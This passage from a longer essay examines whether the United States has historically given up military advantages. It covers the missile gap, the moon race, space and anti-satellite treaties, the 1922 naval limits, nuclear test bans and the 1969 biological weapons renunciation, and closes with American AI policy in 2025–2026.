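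Congress added about $900 million to the air force's budget in 1956. That July, the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, made its first flights over the Soviet Union. Its photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed no Bison bombers. Eisenhower used this evidence to refuse air force requests for more bombers, but he could not reveal it, so the public argument continued.

The error over missiles was larger, as shown by comparing a forecast the agencies completed around the start of 1960 with the number of launchers later analysis found.

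| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the air force | Forecast by most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The air force had reason to favor high estimates, but this explains only part of the error. The army and the navy, which stood to lose money to the air force, forecast later in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have about 50 missiles by mid-1961, still more than ten times the actual number. All the agencies knew that the Soviet Union was testing an intercontinental missile and assumed that it would deploy what it tested. But Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful and wait for a better design, while their premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production.

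To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that missiles did not exist anywhere in the vast Soviet Union. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. In April 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range, and rated four others as possible. The air force replied that the search was missing the evidence. Eisenhower had prolonged the uncertainty by stopping U-2 flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

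Satellites settled the question of how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first fully successful flight of Corona, a secret photographic satellite, returned more usable pictures of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. By September 1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), most agencies had cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, while the air force still estimated about 50. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes a figure of exactly four to the 1961 estimate, but that figure matches the later count. The threat to Europe was much more real, since by the same estimate Moscow had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries.

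In an earlier estimate in the State Department collection, analysts asked whether rapid deployment could give the Soviets a large enough advantage in 1961 to "impose their will". That is close to the definition of decisive advantage, and the analysts feared that the Soviets would gain it. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes early in 1961. But fear cannot fully explain the buildup, because his administration still settled on a force of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

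### The decision to go to the moon

Kennedy took office without a plan to land on the moon. In January 1961 a committee under his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed five motives for a space programme in a report that NASA has published. National prestige came first. The committee treated the need for ballistic missiles separately. That spring Kennedy put off a decision on a lunar programme because the estimated cost of more than $20 billion was too high for him, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

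On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Within a week, an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles was failing at the Bay of Pigs. In his *Memorandum for Vice President* of 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson for a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win".

The wording of the question largely determined the answer. Soviet rockets were more powerful than American ones, so Moscow would probably win any contest over the next few years. In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, saw no chance of beating the Soviets to a space laboratory for several people. But a moon landing needed a far larger rocket than either country had, so the Soviet head start would matter less. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, von Braun (1961) gave the United States "an excellent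 chance" of landing first.

Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, reported that the United States might land on the moon by 1966 or 1967. He argued that other nations would tend to align themselves with the country they expected to lead the world, whatever they thought of American ideals, and that they increasingly judged leadership by achievements in space. NASA head James Webb and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case in a report in May, calling lunar exploration "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". Webb also asked for a later deadline to leave time for problems. On 25 May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing by the end of the decade.

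Johnson and Webb saw prestige as a means to security because they thought it would win allies, so the two motives partly overlapped. But a moon landing offered no way to coerce the Soviet Union or to defend against it. The Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon, would have been useless as a weapon because it needed hours of fuelling with supercooled liquids. The military benefits of space came from other programmes, above all missiles and spy satellites. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Russians.

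Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, including buildings and tracking stations, according to Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*. In 2025 dollars, spending up to the first landing was about $290 billion, according to Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, as CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 per cent for 1965, probably because it uses a narrower budget total that excludes trust funds such as Social Security.

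In a Gallup poll in the spring of 1961, 58 per cent of Americans opposed spending an estimated $40 billion to send someone to the moon, and 33 per cent were in favour. Support was rarely much higher during the 1960s. Congress was keener, and the chairman of the House space committee urged Johnson in May 1961 to show "unequivocal leadership". Yet even Keith Glennan, NASA's first head, wrote in his diary in 1963 that he was concerned about the "crash" nature of the programme (NASA, 2023). Kennedy most wanted to impress audiences abroad. Apollo therefore fits the domestic view's emphasis on prestige, but not its emphasis on public opinion.

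He also misjudged his rival, though less badly than the missile forecasters had. Soviet leaders did not approve a programme to land a cosmonaut on the moon until August 1964, so for three years the United States was racing alone. They then tried seriously, but all four test flights of their giant rocket failed.

### Kennedy's offer to go together

In a speech to the United Nations on 20 September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon with the Soviet Union. He had raised the idea with Khrushchev at a summit in Vienna in June 1961, but Khrushchev had turned it down. By 1963 relations had improved, and the two countries had just signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space. Congress was also cutting NASA's budget request.

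Moscow gave no formal answer. Congress barred NASA from spending any of that year's budget on a joint landing without congressional consent. On 12 November Kennedy told Webb to develop proposals for cooperation, including a joint landing, but Kennedy was assassinated ten days later. Johnson remained publicly open to cooperation but did not press the idea, and NASA carried on alone.

Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father refused joint work in 1961 because it would have shown the Americans how few missiles he had, but was warming to the idea by late 1963. If so, the 1961 refusal fits the bargain view closely, because Soviet engineers used the same rockets for spacecraft and weapons, and joint work would have exposed a military secret. The claim about 1963 is impossible to check, since Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964.

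The offer is also evidence that the American government did not think the moon held a decisive military advantage. If it had, it would not have proposed to share the trip. Kennedy may have wanted a cheaper programme, or a diplomatic success that would serve American prestige as well as a victory would, but he was willing to discuss giving up the race.

### How satellites became worth protecting

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion knocked out some street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. It also released a huge number of fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt around the planet. Satellites passed through this belt on every orbit, and the radiation slowly ruined their solar panels and electronics. At least six failed within months, including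 Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, an American communications satellite launched the day after the explosion.

A nuclear weapon detonated in space could damage every country's satellites, including those of the country that fired it. The United States had much to lose, since its Corona spy satellites had just shown that the feared Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. Soviet officials had denounced such satellites as espionage, but the Soviet Union launched its own successful one in 1962 and dropped its demand for a ban on them in 1963.

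Bombs in orbit offered little advantage over missiles. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Because the Earth turns beneath it, each pass crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometres west of the last, so a bomb comes within reach of a given city only a few times a day. A missile in a silo can reach the city in half an hour at any time. A country would need many satellites to keep a bomb always within reach, for the same reason that later plans for space-based interceptors needed thousands. An orbiting bomb would also be less accurate than a missile, hard to repair and easy for the enemy to track.

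In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly, with American and Soviet support, called on all states not to place such weapons there. The Outer Space Treaty made this a legal obligation in 1967, and the Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, from the moon and from anywhere else in space. It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the moon and other celestial bodies, and it prevents any country from claiming them as territory. This last rule reduced the cost of losing the moon race, since neither side could take possession by landing first. But the treaty leaves a great deal legal:

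- Nuclear missiles may pass through space on the way to their targets.
- Countries may put conventional weapons, including interceptors, in orbit.
- Military satellites may photograph other countries, relay orders and guide weapons.
- Weapons on the ground, at sea or in the air may attack satellites.

In November 1967 McNamara revealed that the Soviet Union was developing a missile that would enter a low orbit and approach the United States from the south, where there were few radars. He said that the missile did not break the treaty because it would drop its warhead before completing an orbit, and that the United States had rejected a similar design years earlier as inferior to ordinary missiles.

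No inspector could visit a satellite to check for a bomb, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that verification worried them. The treaty can still fit the bargain view, because in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal needs no monitoring if a cheat would lose more than it gained by arming. The low value of orbiting bombs also makes the treaty weak evidence of self-denial, because the United States gave up a weapon it had already decided not to build. The moon race and the treaty could coexist because a landing offered prestige that only the winner could have, while bombs in orbit offered little to either side and endangered satellites that both wanted to keep.

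### Anti-satellite weapons

The United States did build weapons to attack satellites. In October 1959 a missile launched from a bomber passed within about 6 kilometres of an American satellite, close enough to destroy it with a nuclear warhead. In the 1960s the army and the air force kept a few nuclear-armed missiles ready on Pacific islands to shoot down satellites. Starfish Prime had shown that using one could disable American satellites too. The army's system closed in 1966 and the air force's in 1975, although the Soviet Union had begun testing an interceptor that exploded beside its target.

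Soviet tests resumed in 1976, and President Ford ordered a new weapon that would destroy a satellite by hitting it. President Carter continued the work while opening talks on a ban, but the talks lapsed in 1979. The new weapon, a small missile launched from an F-15 fighter in a steep climb, destroyed an ageing American satellite on 13 September 1985.

Three months later Congress banned further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union continued the pause in its own tests that it had begun in 1983. Congress renewed the ban in the following years, costs rose, and the air force cancelled the programme in 1988. President Reagan and the air force had wanted the weapon and had shown that it worked, so its cancellation is a better example of restraint than the Outer Space Treaty. It happened because Congress overruled them. Because the ban depended on the Soviet pause, it was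 also close to a mutual limit, and both sides could check by radar whether the other was testing.

The United States kept the ability to destroy satellites. In February 2008 a navy ship used a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy a failing American spy satellite, which officials said carried dangerous fuel. The satellite was low enough that most of the debris fell out of orbit within weeks. China had destroyed a satellite at a much higher altitude in January 2007. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, that test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later. A Russian test in November 2021 added more than 1,500, according to The Washington Times (2026), and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

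On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* (2022) describes the pledge as an attempt to set an international norm and a rebuke to Russia. The United States gave up little by making it. SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) notes that the pledge made explicit what had in effect been American policy since 2008. The pledge restricts tests, not the weapons themselves, and the country had already shown twice that it could hit a satellite. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counts 34 other countries that have made the same commitment, but Russia and China have not.

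In its pledge, the United States chose to limit behaviour that it could verify. It has long opposed a Russian and Chinese draft treaty against weapons in space, in part because it lacks a reliable way to catch cheating. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) gives the example of a spacecraft with a robotic arm that could remove debris or disable another country's satellite. A destructive test, by contrast, leaves a cloud of fragments that many countries can track.

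The pledge is a statement of policy that a president can withdraw at any time. In 2025 the Secure World Foundation still argued for keeping it, but American policy was moving towards competition. That year the United States and Israel cast the only votes against the annual UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space. In December President Trump issued an order on "Ensuring American Space Superiority", and by February 2026 the Space Force was deploying three types of satellite jammer, according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither the jammers nor the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome would break the 2022 pledge or the 1967 treaty. Raju points out that the interceptors would be the first weapons any country has openly deployed in orbit.

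## Limits on warships, nuclear tests and biological weapons

The United States lost little by keeping nuclear bombs out of orbit, because it had already decided not to put them there. Its decisions about warships, nuclear tests and biological weapons are the hardest for the common claim to explain, because they are the most likely cases of the country giving up an advantage it could have had. In 1922 it gave up battleships that were already under construction. In 1963 it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1969 it renounced biological weapons after 25 years of work on them. Since these cases are not typical, they can show whether the United States has ever held back, but not how often it does.

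### The battleships of 1922

In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which had similar guns to battleships but were faster and had thinner armour. President Wilson told an adviser that year that he wanted a bigger navy than Britain's so that the United States could do as it pleased. In 1919 he proposed a further expansion, which a U.S. Navy history puts at more than 50 first-line ships, enough to overtake the British fleet.

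Britain could not have competed for long. It had finished only one battlecruiser since the war and owed the American government more than $4 billion. Japan was trying harder, but its navy took up nearly a third of the national budget. By November 1921 the United States had fifteen battleships and battlecruisers under construction and had spent more than $330 million on them.

That month the naval powers met in Washington. The delegates expected Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes to welcome them. Instead, he named the ships he wanted the navies to scrap or stop building, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. The ships totaled about 1.8 million tons, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Conference*. Hughes also called for a ten-year halt to new construction and proposed larger sacrifices for the United States than for either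 rival (Hughes 1921).

| Country | New ships to give up (tons) | Old ships to scrap (tons) | Limit in the final treaty (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 618,000 | 228,000 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 172,000 | 411,000 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 289,000 | 160,000 | 315,000 |

France and Italy later accepted limits of 175,000 tons each. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* gives 500,000 tons for each of the two largest navies and 300,000 for Japan, the limits Hughes first proposed.

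The numbers changed because Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had almost finished. In return, the United States completed two more of its own and, according to the history site Navy General Board, Britain was allowed to build two new ones. Of its fifteen ships, the United States cancelled eleven, finished two as battleships and converted two into aircraft carriers.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60, so Hughes held out for that figure. Japan also wanted to save money. The National Interest quotes its delegates as hoping to escape a burden of defence "that stifles our industry".

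### Whether the lead was there to give up

Hughes made his offer largely because of pressure from Congress. In December 1920 Senator William Borah proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to halve their naval building. In 1921 the Senate adopted a version of his resolution 74 to 0, and the House 332 to 4. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) attributes this support to the "popular reaction against armaments" that usually follows a great war. Voters had just rejected Wilson's party, and the new president, Warren Harding, saw that limiting armaments would be popular. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* quotes his campaign line that the country needed "not heroics, but healing".

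The government gave up a programme that the navy's senior admirals had advised it to finish. American industry could have built the ships needed for the lead, but Congress would probably not have paid for all of them, let alone for the larger ones needed to match the new designs that Britain and Japan were planning.

Domestic politics explains the decision to accept limits better than any calculation about superiority, because the country could afford the fleet but Congress didn't want it. Hughes probably did trade ships he was unlikely to get for equality with Britain and a fixed margin over Japan, as defenders of the advantage view can say. Their view also allows for limits when Congress won't pay.

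American behaviour after 1922 is harder to explain with the advantage view, because a government seeking superiority would have built the ships the treaty allowed. The treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, but the United States was slow to build them while Japan kept building. The American fleet had fallen well below its permitted strength by 1934, when Congress authorised enough ships to reach the limits.

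A larger battle fleet would not have brought a decisive advantage either. Few American officials expected to fight the British, and the fleet would have been useful mainly against Japan, thousands of miles from American bases.

### How the naval limits worked and ended

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it laid down a replacement ship, how large the ship would be and when it was finished. A battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch, and legislatures published its funding. Weight was harder to judge by eye, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Such cheating gave a navy somewhat better ships without changing who had the larger fleet. This fits the bargain view, since the parties could verify what mattered most without letting inspectors into their dockyards.

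The competition moved to cruisers, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed in London to limit those too, along with destroyers and submarines. By then many Japanese officers regarded their navy's lower ratio as an insult. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty, which gave its rivals two years' warning before the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The limits had restrained all three navies for more than a decade, but they depended on Japan continuing to prefer them to an arms race.

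### Three inspections or seven

Limits on nuclear testing were much harder to verify. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing late in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test.

The negotiators could not agree on underground tests. A test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, and underwater microphones can pick up a test at sea. (Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had relied on tests being easy to detect when they proposed forgoing the hydrogen bomb.) An underground test mainly shakes the ground, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit the sites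 of some suspicious tremors each year.

By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

A made-up case shows what was at stake. Suppose that instruments record $N$ unexplained tremors in a year, $h$ of them are secret tests, and inspectors visit $q$ sites at random and recognise any test they visit. The chance that they catch at least one is

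$$1-\binom{N-h}{q}\Big/\binom{N}{q}$$

If five of 70 tremors are secret tests and inspectors choose which tremors to investigate at random, three inspections have a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one test and seven have a 42 per cent chance. If there is only one secret test, the chances are about 4 and 10 per cent. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Even so, seven inspections could discourage a long series of tests but not a single test, and a sceptical senator could have objected to either three or seven inspections.

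Khrushchev saw the inspections as a cover for spying. He also believed American negotiators had hinted they would accept about three inspections, and he felt they had made him look foolish by asking for more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban anyway, and Kennedy could not be sure the Senate would approve one even with seven inspections.

In August 1963 the three governments agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The ban covered exactly the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory and left out those that would have required inspectors, which is close to what Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection predicts.

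### The tests that continued underground

The partial ban did little to slow American weapons work. In return for their support, the Joint Chiefs asked for a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Kennedy agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 to 19. The United States carried out 1,030 tests between 1945 and 1992, about two thirds of them after 1963. Some of the later tests were of warheads small enough for one missile to carry several.

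The ban had some military drawbacks. The United States could no longer test very large bombs, which the Soviet Union had developed further, although McNamara told the Senate that the country did not need them. It also could not detonate nuclear-armed interceptors in the air to learn how badly they would blind its own radars, a question that troubled McNamara when he considered missile defence. But the treaty mostly stopped American, Soviet and British tests from spreading radioactive fallout, as the public had wanted. People had been alarmed to learn that fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth.

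Kennedy's government therefore gave up a method of testing more than it gave up an advantage. Someone who holds the advantage view can fairly say that the competition moved to what the treaty still allowed.

### A ban that the United States observes but has not ratified

Congress stopped American underground nuclear tests in 1992 by passing a nine-month moratorium and strict limits on any tests after that. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed it because it was part of a spending bill he wanted. The last American test took place in September 1992. Russia had last tested in 1990 and Britain in 1991, and France and China stopped in 1996 (Bugos and Masterson, 2021, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*). All five countries signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans every nuclear explosion.

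The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was unusually good for the United States, which had carried out more tests than all other countries combined and had the best computers for simulating explosions. A ban would have preserved its lead in knowledge. The treaty also provided for a worldwide network of sensors and for on-site inspections. The Senate nevertheless rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, far short of the two thirds needed. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that ageing warheads might one day need testing.

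The advantage view does not explain this vote well, since it implies that the country will sign limits that favour it. The bargain view also has some trouble explaining it, because the sensors were far better than those of 1963. The debate was short and bitterly partisan, and senators who distrusted President Clinton had little reason to give him a success. Yet the United States has observed the ban for more than three decades.

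Small tests are still the main point of dispute. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. American scientists tried this in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 and found that the cavity weakened the seismic signal about seventyfold. At that ratio, a one-kiloton test produces the same signal as a blast of about 14 tons without a cavity.

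The United States interprets the treaty as banning any test that produces a nuclear yield, even one from a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction. Washington has long suspected Russia of conducting such tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not settle whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up.

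In February 2026 a senior State Department official said Trump was prepared to resume nuclear testing. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he cited Russian violations and secret underground blasts in China. China's delegate to a disarmament conference denied that his country had ever broken the ban, according to the Star Tribune.

American policy was mixed later in the year. According to NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American warheads, a chemical explosion under the Nevada desert on 30 September improved the country's ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion imitated the muffled nuclear tests that China is alleged to conduct. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October the administration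 was pressing China to allow visits to each other's nuclear sites. In late November, supporters of explosive nuclear testing were still waiting for it to resume. One supporter, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, wants to learn how well modern equipment would withstand a nuclear explosion, according to Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear*.

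### What the biological programme could do

Of all these cases, biological weapons are the closest to a president giving up a weapon that worked. By 1969 the American military had accepted seven agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). In trials over the Pacific in 1965, aircraft released live bacteria upwind of tugboats carrying caged monkeys, to see how far an infectious cloud would travel. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had "finally reached fruition" just when President Nixon ended it.

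The review began in April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a study because he expected criticism of chemical and biological weapons to grow. Declassified papers in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) show that Henry Kissinger and his staff shared his concern. American forces' use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing protests at home and abroad. In 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial.

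In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council summarised the choices for Nixon's advisers:

| Choice | Who supported it | Staff's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lethal and other biological weapons | Possibly the Joint Chiefs | Unacceptable political cost and no military gain to offset it |
| Keep only weapons that incapacitate | Possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost; some use against poorly equipped enemies |
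| Keep researching both attack and defence | Possibly the Joint Chiefs | High political cost; doubtful military value |
| Research defence only | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs | Enough for the threat, and compatible with a British proposal for a treaty |

The staff accepted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but they doubted that a president would ever have a good reason to release it. Nobody could be sure where the disease would spread, and victims would take days to fall ill, so the agent would be useless for stopping an advancing army. It would also be slow as retaliation, and in an all-out war it would add little to the damage from nuclear weapons. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility".

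Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, also argued that by perfecting biological weapons, the United States would show poorer countries how to threaten it with mass death at a fraction of the price of a nuclear arsenal. Almost any industrial state, he argued, could make them. This was an appeal to American advantage, since the United States led in expensive weapons and had the most to lose if a cheap substitute spread.

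On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited research to defence. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) directed officials to use the term "The Biological Research Program". The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon also saw a political benefit. On 26 November, according to Wampler, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

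Davis objects that Nixon left the false impression that the biological weapons were uncontrollable and had never worked. Davis's evidence shows that the programme could have killed enormous numbers of people, but the staff's main objection to it was that nuclear weapons could already do that. Nixon agreed, and told a speechwriter that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it.

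The renunciation therefore only partly meets the test of giving up a useful weapon. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, but the president, the Secretary of Defense and the science advisers thought they added almost nothing. Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons supports this reading. The military saw a battlefield use for nerve gas because, if an enemy used it first, retaliating with it would force the enemy's troops to fight in masks and heavy clothing too. Nixon kept a stockpile of about 30,000 tons of chemical agents and promised only not to use lethal ones first. The United States agreed to give up chemical weapons in 1993, under a treaty with thorough inspections and after the Soviet collapse had removed the main reason for having them. It destroyed the last of them in 2023.

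### The treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The convention bans making or keeping biological agents except in types and amounts that suit peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

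At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, before they signed the treaty. They wanted to use new genetic engineering techniques to make germs better suited to war. Part of the pressure came from Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen far behind and who found that a military purpose was the best way to fund it.

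The core of the programme was Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian biotechnology. Davis estimates that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, with another 15,000 people in military laboratories. At least nine sites could each make hundreds of tons of agent, and Soviet engineers prepared long-range missiles to carry plague.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the plant but could not disprove Moscow's claim that bad meat was to blame. The West learned the full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

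American restraint did not bring Soviet restraint, and the Soviets may not have fully believed in it. According to Davis, Soviet leaders did not think the United States would be foolish enough to give up such a capability. American agencies gave them grounds for doubt. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested Washington had a hidden programme. The CIA also kept a small illegal stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, that came to light in 1975. Inspections might have removed some of these suspicions, but they would not have ended the ambitions of Soviet biologists and generals, which on Zilinskas's account mattered at least as much.

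The convention failed as a mutual limit for two decades, but the United States kept to its own decision and did not restart an offensive programme even when it learned of the Soviet violations. It could safely refrain because it had never counted on Soviet compliance. Nixon privately called the treaty silly and said that it meant nothing. The United States can evidently give up a weapon without verification if its security does not depend on the rival doing the same, but this is no precedent for a technology in which a cheater would gain a decisive lead.

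The United States has since refused to add inspections. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft agreement on monitoring, saying that it would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. These objections match almost exactly the two conditions under which Coe and Vaynman expect a verified deal to fail.

### Wider collections of restraint

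In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists other technologies that states, firms or inventors delayed or dropped. His military examples include nuclear-powered cruise missiles, "death dust" made from radioactive material, weather control, and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller had in mind. He adds that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

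Maas warns that people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The warning applies to the cases of 1922 and 1969, and the best protection against these errors is to rely on what officials wrote before they decided.

His list has the opposite weakness, because he chose cases that ended in restraint and did not count the equally tempting technologies that governments went on to build. The list shows that restraint happens, but not how common it is. Some of his explanations are also debatable. He attributes the end of Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of orbiting interceptors, to concern about risks and treaties, but the swarm was also easy to destroy, and the Soviet threat had disappeared.

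Most of the abandoned nuclear programmes belonged to other countries, including several allies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, that the United States had pressed to stop. In those cases Washington was protecting its lead by restraining others. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, find that the two superpowers worked together to limit other countries' nuclear programmes even while competing with each other. The resulting controls were weaker than some people wanted but more durable than attempts to deny rivals conventional military technology.

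*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a narrower rule. The group looks for cases in which someone had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would not soon fall on themselves. It has investigated cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Weapons appear only in its list of plausible cases that nobody has yet examined.

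AI Impacts' summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, attributes much of the restraint to social norms backed by regulation, and to scientists who can steer a field while it is young. It also raises a serious doubt about its own cases, because the benefits of nuclear power or faster vaccines would have been spread across society, so it is unclear whether any one decision-maker was strongly tempted. A government that expects a decisive advantage from a weapon, by contrast, would keep much of the benefit for itself. It could also work in secret, and AI Impacts' best example of this is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

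Excalibur, a proposed laser powered by a nuclear explosion, comes closest of the entries on both lists to a weapon with the potential to be decisive. Teller told Reagan's advisers that it could destroy large numbers of Soviet missiles in flight. The government tested it underground for years and dropped it after the tests failed to show that it would work.

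## American policy on advanced AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the United States openly tried to stay ahead of China in AI. It sped up development at home, restricted China's access to the best chips and accepted almost no limits on its own work. Its agreements with China amount to promises to talk and a loose understanding about human control of military decisions. But the same government also approved the sale of powerful chips to China, its main rival, so its policy was not purely one of racing.

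Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. An official promise to discuss SI may therefore refer to ordinary chatbots as much as to more powerful systems.

### The race as official policy

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

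The White House set out the policy most fully in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. In the introduction, officials described a race for global dominance in AI and compared it to the space race. They expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. That would be a large and lasting lead but not a decisive advantage, since setting standards does not let a country get its way by force.

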